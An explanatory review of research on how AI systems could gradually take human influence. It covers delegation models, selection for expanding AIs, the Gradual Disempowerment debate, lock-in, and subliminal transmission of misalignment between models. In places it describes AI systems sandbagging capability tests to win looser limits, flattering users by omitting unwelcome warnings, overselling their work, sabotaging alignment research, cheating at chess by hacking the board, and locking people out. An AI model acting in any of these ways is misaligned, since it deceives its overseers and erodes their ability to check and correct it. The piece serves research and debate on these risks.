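Later writers have questioned whether the usual remedies would work on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that incentive pay does not influence an AI agent, which leaves human review and limits built into the agent. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement would work either when agents make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that the classic models of delegation assume the principal knows how far the agent's preferences differ from their own, which is unrealistic for AI.

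*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops this assumption, and some of its results favour Hanson. Its basic model can describe an AI that decides how much a company orders. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 truckload, and only the AI knows it. The company's loss is the square of the error. Suppose the AI always wants to order a quarter of a truckload too much.

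| What the company does | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always orders half a truckload, ignoring the AI | 0.083 |
| Lets the AI order whatever it wants | 0.063 |
| Lets the AI order up to three quarters of a truckload | 0.042 |

The company does better by trusting a biased AI than by ignoring it, and better still by setting a limit. If the bias is below half a truckload, the best limit is one truckload minus the bias. If the bias is larger, the company should ignore the AI.

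If the company doesn't know the AI's bias, it might try to infer it by testing how capable the AI is. An AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable AIs are less biased, the test works, because an AI can earn a looser limit only by showing abilities that come with a smaller bias. The company then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable AIs are more biased, the company would want to give them tighter limits, but a capable AI could fail the test on purpose and get the looser limit meant for a weaker one. The test is then useless, and the company can do no better than set the same limit for all of them.

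Bergemann and colleagues also show how a weak AI could keep a strong one in check, even if the weak one had a bias of its own. The designers give the weak AI a menu of reward schemes for the strong AI, each of which cancels out a particular bias. If the weak AI picks the wrong scheme, the strong AI will sometimes take an extreme action that the weak AI strongly dislikes. The weak AI therefore prefers to pick the right scheme, and the strong AI does exactly what people want. This requires the weak AI to know the strong one's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. People must also control the strong AI's rewards, and those rewards must motivate it, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* denies that they do.

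These results are preliminary. The model can show that the company gains from each order it delegates, but because the model is static, the AI never saves anything from one order to the next.

### From a small share to a large one

A simple model shows what saving can do. Let *r* be the resources that AIs hold divided by the resources that people hold, and suppose that *r* is multiplied by *k* every year. If AIs start with 1% of the total, *r* starts at 1/99. They hold half when *r* reaches 1, which takes *t* years, where

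k<sup>t</sup> = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln k.

| k | Years until AIs hold 10% | Years until AIs hold 50% | Years until AIs hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.05 | 49 | 94 | 139 |
| 1.2 | 13 | 25 | 37 |

People could be getting richer meanwhile. If human wealth grew by 3% a year and *k* were 1.05, people would be about 16 times as rich when AIs caught up with them after 94 years. This is relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks.

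Agency rents alone wouldn't keep *k* constant. Suppose that nobody's wealth grows and that each year AIs collect and save rents worth 0.1% of what people hold. In the first year *r* rises by 10%, because AIs have so little to begin with. AIs would take about 683 years to hold half of all wealth, rather than the 48 or so it would take if *r* kept rising by 10% a year, because the rents don't grow as the AIs get richer. To keep *k* well above 1, AIs have to use their wealth to get more, and do it faster than people can. For example, they might spend their rents on computing time and use it to take on more work, which would earn them further rents.

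An AI with a limited goal has no reason to reinvest its rents. If it spent them on what it wanted and kept its holdings fixed while human wealth grew by 3% a year, its share of total wealth would fall from 1% to about 0.5% in 24 years. The danger can therefore depend more on whether the AI reinvests its rents than on how large they are. But even modest tastes can lead to reinvestment if they have no limit. For example, a purchasing AI that wanted as many high scores as possible would use extra computing time to do more purchasing and earn more of them.

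AIs could steadily accumulate influence under several conditions. They might have goals so ambitious that more resources would always help. Or most AIs might have limited goals, while selection favours the few that expand. People could also keep delegating decisions to them. Suppose managers start by giving the purchasing AI 1% of their decisions and then hand over a tenth of the remainder each year. The AI will make half of the decisions in less than seven years, whether or not it wants to. The company would then be the main cause of the AI's influence, although the AI's unintended preferences would affect more and more of what the company did.

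### Would buyers choose AIs that expand?

Selection can make ambitious AIs common even if they start out rare. Suppose 1% of the AIs at work tend to expand, and their ratio to contented AIs grows by 20% each year. After about 25 years, expanding AIs make up half the total, even though no individual AI has changed its goals.

But where people still choose which AIs to use, an AI can expand only if buyers keep giving it work. *What failure looks like* allows for this, since Christiano expects influence-seeking patterns to dominate unless they face competition or a successful effort to suppress them.

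Buyers could shrink the expanding AIs' share if they stopped using more than one in six of them each year. If they stopped using only 10% a year, the ratio of expanding to contented AIs would still rise by about 8% a year, and the expanding AIs would make up half after about 60 years. If they stopped using 20%, the ratio would fall by about 4% a year, and the expanding AIs would slowly become a negligible share. However, buyers have to be able to tell the two kinds apart. If they dropped 20% of the expanding AIs but mistakenly dropped 10% of the contented ones too, the ratio would rise again.

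A company choosing between equally capable AIs has good reason to pick the one that demands the least for itself. guive expects developers to want the same thing if AIs gain the right to wages, because a developer would recover its training costs only if the AI chose to hand over its wages. On this view, the market would select against AIs that want to invest their earnings in their own projects.

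This works best against ambition that harms the buyer. If the purchasing AI diverts computing time that the manufacturer has paid for, the manufacturer will want a different one. But if the AI serves the manufacturer perfectly and uses its good reputation to win work from hospitals and ministries, the manufacturer loses nothing. Any harm from concentrating so many decisions in one AI would fall mostly on other people. The developer may be pleased, because if it charges for usage, it earns more when its AI finds more to do.

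AIs may also replace the human buyers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* predicts that AI agents will act on behalf of other agents whose objectives are unknown. If the purchasing AI hires another AI to check shipping costs, it might choose the cheapest, the most accurate, or the one whose reports make the purchasing AI's own work look best. People would still set the rules for such choices, but they would see few of the choices. AIs that help build their successors would have even more influence over which tendencies survive.

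An AI that hands over all its wages costs less than its rivals, so more companies will use it. This selection against rents could also give AIs influence that doesn't depend on wealth. Such an AI would own nothing, and the AI share in the compounding model would be zero. Yet it might draw up the shortlists for half the purchasing departments in the country and write the reports that their buyers learn the trade from.

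## Can people lose influence even if no AI seeks it?

People could lose much of their influence to AI systems that never sought it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if each AI behaved well.

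The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these institutions through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions can't run without them.
3. As institutions come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
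4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AIs may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. Money can buy political influence, for example.
6. If enough institutions drift away from human interests together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

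The argument depends heavily on the second claim, which is hard to test. Every modern economy so far has needed people, so nobody knows how much of the benefit people get from these economies depends on that need.

### An economy that needs fewer people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of national income for over a century. So people do most of the buying and much of the producing. Someone who wants a coffee can get one because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she does useful work too.

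Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well. People would then lose their wages and their power to strike. An industry that struggles to hire because its work is harmful could use AIs instead.

Companies would have strong reasons to switch to AI. A new buyer takes years to train, while a second copy of the purchasing AI costs only computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people, and few such rules apply to AI. Automation could also speed up just because people expect it. If students think AIs will soon do all the purchasing, few will train as buyers, and the manufacturer will need the AI because it can't find human buyers.

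Rising wages would be poor evidence that people's position was secure, because wages might rise before they fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

### Culture without human carriers

Ideas, customs and songs evolve a little like living things, because some are copied more than others. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help people, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But even harmful ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of what was published, such a belief could survive without human believers.

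AIs could also try out new ideas much faster than people learn to resist them. Society has taken decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that AIs help to preserve. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small. The example shows that AIs can preserve a cultural pattern, but not yet that they can spread one people would reject, since Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating.

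### A state that needs fewer citizens

Rulers who need skilled workers and willing soldiers have a reason to provide schools and political rights. They also depend on officials and police officers, who can refuse an order. Even a dictator has to worry about a coup or an uprising.

States that live mainly on oil money give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Their governments need less from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might be in a similar position. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and AI could remove that need too.

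An AI police force might stop a protest before it began. AIs might also draft and interpret laws that people couldn't follow without AI help. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak in many ways. His most obvious example is North Korea, whose people would have changed their government long ago if they had almost any say in it.

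### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People are relatively disempowered if they lose influence but stay well off, and absolutely disempowered if they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Suppose people control $70 of the $100 spent in an economy. If the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%, they control $100 of $1,000, so they are about 43% richer but have a seventh of their former share. If their share fell to 5% instead, they would have $50, and even that might buy little if AIs had bid up the price of land and energy.

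Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction to culture and the state, where the absolute form includes losing basic freedoms as well as going hungry.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on investments or state payments, while most economic activity serves AI operations | People can't afford necessities, though entertainment may be cheap and plentiful |
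| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AIs make and select most of what people see | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services are good and elections continue, but voters have little effect on policy | The state treats people as a nuisance to be managed |

A relative loss of influence can look like success. Many Indigenous peoples in North America produce more elaborate traditional art than before and share it more widely, yet they have little influence over the states they live in.

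### Does one loss speed up the others?

People could lose influence even though institutions can keep each other in check. Governments can regulate companies that misbehave, for instance, but companies can also influence governments. Tobacco firms spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes.

Attempts to protect people's influence can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI eliminates wages and the government replaces them with a payment to everyone. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the government for income, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Letting the government police AI-made culture would give it more power over what people read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help only if AI-made culture hadn't already changed what they voted for.

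In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, co-author of the review of principal-agent theory described earlier, asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't help keep each other serving people if all three do so tolerably well to begin with.

Whether links between the economy and the state speed up people's overall loss of influence depends on how those links work. Suppose people would otherwise lose 5 percentage points of influence over the economy and 1 point over the state each year, but the level of influence over each also pulls the other towards it with equal strength. People then lose influence over the state faster and over the economy more slowly, but the average still falls by 3 points a year, so the link doesn't add to the overall loss. The loss accelerates only if each loss makes the next one larger, as would happen if AI companies spent their growing profits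 on lobbying for looser rules. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible examples of such loops but don't measure how strong they are.

### Would owning capital protect people?

Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages, but points out that they would still own the companies, land and machines. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AIs earned wages, competition among easily copied AIs might push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. People would not need to be clever investors, because AIs could invest for them.

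Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to own a share of everything in an economy changing so quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites English landowners, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that today's rich may not own future wealth, but because those entrepreneurs were human, it gives no reason to think that AIs will own it.

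Kulveit also argued that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, so people who live on their investments need a trustworthy state more than workers do. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might.

The same commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant replied that AIs face at least the same restrictions, so these rules don't help AIs overtake people. Davidson thinks such rules would instead concentrate wealth among the few people allowed to invest.

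Owning something also doesn't guarantee control over it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name. Medieval kings had a good deal of say over taxes and how to spend them, but the present King has very little. Someone whose AI manages her investments could receive a statement every month and have no real influence over any of the companies she owns.

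An AI could use resources for its own ends without owning them. If the purchasing AI wanted more tasks to be scored on, it might persuade the manufacturer to pay for extra computing capacity as a business investment. The AI would then have no recorded income to tax. Davidson agreed that this blurring of consumption and investment was a distinctive way for an economy to shift towards what AIs want.

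Davidson has a good answer to the claim that everyone would become poor, but a weaker one to the claim that most people would lose influence. He accepts that AI could concentrate economic power among very few people.

### Would people still choose their own culture?

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they are the ones buying it. People who let AI-made entertainment take over their lives would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

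Kulveit replied that culture determines what customers want. People in India and Pakistan, often with very little money, run anonymous social media accounts that already influence right-wing politics in America, including the opinions of much richer people. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs that produced culture. But an owner who earns money from clicks may not care what the AI says.

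Another commenter compared AIs to the writers of the French Enlightenment. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because he was much wittier than any defender of the aristocracy. The commenter doubted that AIs arguing for AI power would have this advantage. If a small budget could produce almost perfectly engaging material, defenders of human control could compete even if their opponents had 99 times as much money.

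### Could even the leaders lose control?

Davidson's strongest objection is that leaders with aligned AIs could prevent their own loss of power. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies number only a few dozen, and each could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose power, then act to stop it. So he would expect a few people to end up with most of the power. He guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

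Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how institutions work, because people at the top often serve the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AIs were loyal to the government as a whole, officials could approve decisions that none of them really made. If the AIs were instead loyal to the president personally, that would turn a republic into a dictatorship and provoke resistance from officials and citizens.

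He again used the example of British kings, who kept their titles while losing their power. A commenter objected that the process was hardly peaceful. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power partly because they knew this. On this view, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is much closer to open defection.

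Another co-author of the paper suggested in the comments that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader could accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to an AI. Rivals would have to accept similar deals or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to stop might fail to agree on how to share the benefits of stopping. Davidson couldn't see why people would *never* manage to regain control if the AIs weren't seeking power, though this leaves open whether people would lose control in the first place.

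One commenter observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. People have survived rule by powerful organisations that didn't share their interests, but only while those organisations needed them. This is partly why economic dependence matters so much to the argument, since a badly aligned AI might do limited damage in an economy that still needed people. But need isn't the only thing that restrains governments. Most rich countries support people who are too old or ill to work, though it probably helps that these people can vote and have relatives with jobs.

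### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual loss of control for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people barely resist. The feedback loops in these scenarios always make things worse, and people never push back hard enough to correct them.

History suggests that workers might resist being displaced by AI. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička thinks that workers displaced by AI may be better at organising because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, since their laws and institutions differ so much.

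People may even react before the technology arrives. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to prevent the takeover. This is the opposite of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of upheaval, in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough transforms society before the breakthrough happens.

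Some of this criticism fits other writers better. Jedlička's clearest quoted example of assuming uninterrupted progress is a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which explicitly leaves out external disruptions. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, though mainly to argue that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. Their argument doesn't depend on steady progress. A five-year pause would delay the loss of influence, but it would prevent it only if people used the time to change how their institutions worked.

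The machine-breakers mostly failed, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Resistance is probably most effective early, because strikes work only while employers need the strikers.

### What conversations with AI reveal

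Some early evidence about how AI affects people's control over their own lives comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over one week in December 2025. The paper lists Sharma and McCain as affiliated with Anthropic, and its other two authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman who loves a local forest asks an AI to write her response to a plan to clear it. If she submits a text that doesn't express her views, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she still knows what she thinks. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, because someone who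 relies on satellite navigation instead of the stars can still go where she wants.

Researchers usually can't tell from a conversation what a person truly values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three measures. An AI that failed to correct a minor factual error would get a mild rating for distorting beliefs, while one that confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would get a severe one. The larger model also rated warning signs, such as whether the user was in crisis.

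| What the study looked for | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
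| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Others sent messages the AI had written for them and regretted it, some saying "it wasn't me".

The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This test is fairly forgiving, because a model that regularly confused moderate cases with severe ones could still pass. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since they include only people who revealed the problem in the same conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues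 don't know why, and the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed.

The study can't show whether people as a whole are losing influence. It examined one company's chatbot, one conversation at a time, and didn't compare the chatbot's effects with those of other sources of advice, such as friends or newspapers. A society could also lose a great deal of influence through conversations that all received the best possible rating. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where the study found little danger to users' beliefs and values. But if AI is replacing human workers, it may well be replacing them in this kind of work.

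The most worrying finding for the longer term may be that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that predicts which answers people prefer, of the kind used to train chatbots. Although its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

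### What does misalignment add?

Suppose a manager asks the purchasing AI whether to raise its own signing limit from $50,000 to $200,000. An aligned AI would try to help her make a decision she would still endorse if she understood all the consequences. A misaligned but content AI would want only a high score for its answer. Neither would want the higher limit for its own sake.

| What would happen if she raised the limit | Aligned adviser | Content adviser |
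|---|---|---|
| The company would save money now and later | Recommends it | Recommends it |
| Costly mistakes would appear within weeks | Advises against it | Advises against it, because the mistakes would lower its score |
| The company would save money now, but in five years nobody there could buy anything without the AI | Explains the danger and suggests safeguards | Recommends it if managers rate that answer more highly |

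The two advisers differ only in the last case, and it would take years for events to show which gave the better answer. The content adviser only has to leave out a true but unwelcome warning, which it can do without lying or wanting power.

A content adviser could also be biased against AI. If managers distrusted AI and gave higher scores to cautious answers, it would recommend too little delegation. This kind of misalignment therefore reduces human influence only where people prefer to hear that they should hand over more. The thumbs-up data suggest that people often do, but they come mainly from personal conversations, and a manager with a budget to protect might be less likely to welcome that advice.

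A consistent bias also does more harm than random mistakes. Suppose two AI advisers each get two questions out of 20 wrong. The first adviser's mistakes tend to cancel out because it is equally likely to recommend too much delegation or too little, while the second's add up because it always recommends too much. If thousands of companies used copies of the second adviser, it would push them all towards delegating too much.

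An aligned adviser wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose ten companies compete, and each gains 3 by handing its decisions to AI but makes every company, including itself, lose 1. Delegating leaves a company better off by 2, so a loyal adviser would recommend it. But if all ten delegate, each gains 3 and loses 10, a net loss of 7. A truthful adviser could at least warn the companies that they needed a common rule. If managers found such warnings tiresome, an adviser that tried to keep them content would leave the warnings out, and the companies might never discuss a rule.

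Davidson describes a similar scenario when he tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. About 20 companies develop leading AIs, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies stop offering more truthful ones. Eventually, the AIs keep over 99% of the value they produce for their own purposes. Davidson considers the story coherent but unlikely, partly because companies have good reasons to want truthful AIs for their own use. He also thinks that AIs that must be truthful about things people can check might also be truthful about everything else.

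Davidson also doubts that such partly misaligned AIs would last. Companies would have millions of AIs work on alignment. If those AIs were aligned well enough, they would make their successors even better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. A content AI falls in between. It would produce research that earned high scores whether or not the research was any good. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, because such an AI would have no reason to stop them from improving their checks. But noticing a problem doesn't always fix it. Redwood Research's staff could see that Claude was overselling its work, and they still had to deal with it every day.

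Even truthful advisers help only people who listen to them. When one of the paper's defenders asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today, Davidson conceded that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a future that was comfortable but much worse than it could have been. He thought they were less likely to miss a threat to everyone's lives. The manager's decision about the signing limit carries the first kind of risk. Each time she follows the AI's advice to delegate more, her staff get less practice at purchasing, so fewer of them could tell her if its next answer is wrong.

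## Could people take the influence back, or would it be locked in?

After ten good years, the manufacturer decides to take purchasing back from its AI and withdraws the AI's authority to sign contracts. If the AI locks the managers out of the ordering system, it has defected openly, which contradicts the assumption that it never would. If it hands over the passwords and unfinished contracts, and people take over the buying again, then the transfer of influence was reversible.

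But even if the AI handed over everything, the company could still fail to take the work back. Its last experienced buyer might have retired three years ago, leaving nobody who remembers why the company stopped using a cheaper steel supplier. Orders would go out late, and within days the managers would ask the AI to start again. A more careful company would foresee this and never try, so it would never find out whether its AI would have given the work up.

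### Why people might not try

People may no longer have the skills to take the influence back. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how governments could lose them. Public bodies that keep reacting to crises lose the analysts who could plan ahead. Once their expertise falls below a critical level, rebuilding it would take money that the next crisis and the AI systems also need. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years. No government like this exists yet, so the dates reflect the model's assumptions, and the simulation does little more than illustrate the mechanism.

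Going back can also become too expensive while managers wait for proof that relying on the AI was a mistake. Suppose that doing its own purchasing again would be worth $3 million to the manufacturer. Switching back would cost $1 million in the first year and 20% more for each year of delay, as purchasing staff leave and other departments build their systems around the AI. After just over six years, the switch would cost more than it is worth. If a manager waits ten years to be sure that relying on the AI was a mistake, keeping it will by then be the better choice.

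Competition also makes it harder to take the influence back. Once all ten companies in the earlier example have delegated their decisions, a company that takes its own back alone gives up 3 and saves itself only 1. All ten would be better off if they took their decisions back together, but someone would have to organise that.

Or people may not want their influence back. Buyers who learned the trade from the AI's reports may think the AI does the job as it should. In that case they won't complain or try to take their influence back, so nobody will see an attempt fail.

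These obstacles are easier to prevent than to remove. The manufacturer could have human buyers handle a twentieth of its contracts to keep them in practice. Sahoo proposes that governments similarly protect budgets for long-term planning and require people to deliberate over some decisions themselves, and accepts that this would be inefficient. But a company or country that skipped the expense would look better managed every year until it needed the skills.

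### How long could it last?

A loss of influence that people could reverse in a decade is very different from one that lasts for a million years. Lock-in is a state in which particular values or institutions persist for a very long time and nobody can realistically change them. *What is lock-in* cites a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, which requires a single decision-making body at the top of the world order whose values never change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition, under which a feature of the future is locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain.

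The broader definition counts people as locked in if they could take their influence back but never will. A definition based on what people are *able* to change leaves their case unclear. Forethought avoids that kind of definition partly because it's hard to judge whether beings are able to make a change when somebody has designed them not to want it. The same difficulty arises with people whose wishes AI advisers have shaped.

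Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make extreme lock-in technically possible. If AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, they say, an institution could use it to preserve its values exactly, keep acting on them and defend itself for millions of years.

Preserving the values is the easiest part of lock-in. An institution could store an AI mind that understood its founders' views in detail and consult it about new cases, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. The institution could also keep several copies and correct damage by majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of a particular error before the next check, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

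Acting on the values is harder, because an AI's values might gradually change as it keeps learning. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also have many AIs with different experiences vote on the decision. A very cautious institution could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, though this would mean giving up progress in philosophy.

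To defend itself, the institution would have to start out more powerful than everyone else. It would then try to block the ways governments have fallen in the past.

| What has ended or changed governments | Why it might not work against an institution run by AIs |
|---|---|
| Foreign invasion, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A dominant institution would have no outside rival of similar strength |
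| The ageing and death of leaders | AIs don't age, and copies in many places would survive accidents |
| New technology that favours new values, as farming favoured hierarchy | No invention would give a weak group enough of an advantage to catch up |
| Coups and revolts | Loyal AIs could replace the soldiers and officials who might join one |

Some of these defences may matter less than others. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Forethought mentions, ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only about four years.

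Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. They are most confident about preserving information and resisting attack, and less confident about keeping AIs faithful to the chosen values. That uncertainty matters here because the AIs are misaligned. An institution staffed by AIs that mainly wanted high scores might be powerful without being stable. However, the founders could start with an institution stable enough to last a few decades and strengthen it along the way. They wouldn't have to plan for a million years or ever choose a moment to lock anything in.

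AIs could make values or institutions last without seizing power, by helping to train their successors, shaping what people believe, or administering rules that people chose once.

### AIs that help train their successors

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough, because people still supervised this work and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Other reports are mixed on how much the change matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the slowest step. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

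These figures measure who does the work, and are only weak evidence of who decides what the next model should value. People can keep making that decision while AIs do nearly everything else. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which people still set the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. But an AI that writes training data for its successor could influence the successor's values without anyone deciding that it should.

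Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen through what they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that models trained on numbers or computer code from a misaligned model also picked up its misalignment.

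More complicated traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. In another experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

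An inspector who read every line of such training data would find nothing wrong with it. A habit of chasing scores, like the purchasing AI's, could therefore reach a successor even if the developers had removed every example of score-chasing. However, Dubiński and colleagues tested stand-ins for misalignment, such as cheating at chess, and the strength of the effect depended heavily on the training method. In several experiments, the student learned from the teacher's finished text and also from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next words or word-pieces.

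The effect is also much weaker between different models. Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls didn't pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that some transfer is possible between models with different random starting weights or different designs, but it was usually slight. A training run passed their test if the student acquired more of the teacher's preference than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were copies of one small model, 97% of runs passed, and those runs typically raised the preference by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% passed, and those runs typically raised it by less than one point.

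This is probably because each model represents a trait in its own way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity, which researchers can add to the model to bring out the trait. A direction taken from one model reliably helps predict that model's text, but helps less with another model's text. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. One paper is titled *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), but Tang and colleagues found the effect without LoRA, though in a model far smaller than commercial ones.

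Developers who want to stop the inheritance can therefore start each generation from a fresh model, but checking the training text isn't enough. Askin and colleagues had student models write their own training text while a misaligned teacher only scored each word. The misalignment still passed to the students, and more strongly than when they copied the teacher's answers. More hopefully, they also found that training a misaligned model on good examples of almost any single kind of task, such as summarising, removed nearly all of its misalignment, whichever task had caused it. Using an aligned teacher also worked.

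A trait that passes between models by accident also tends to fade unless something keeps renewing it. In every experiment in *Beyond Owls*, the student ended up with a weaker version of the teacher's trait. If each generation passed on 60% of a trait, only about 8% would remain after five generations. But if graders still rewarded the trait, so that training added back a tenth of its full strength each generation, it would settle at a quarter of full strength (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25). It would stay there until somebody fixed the grading, and then fade again.

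### AIs that shape what people believe

If people came to share the values reflected in an AI's conduct, they would not want to correct it. Whether this could happen depends partly on how persuasive AIs are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

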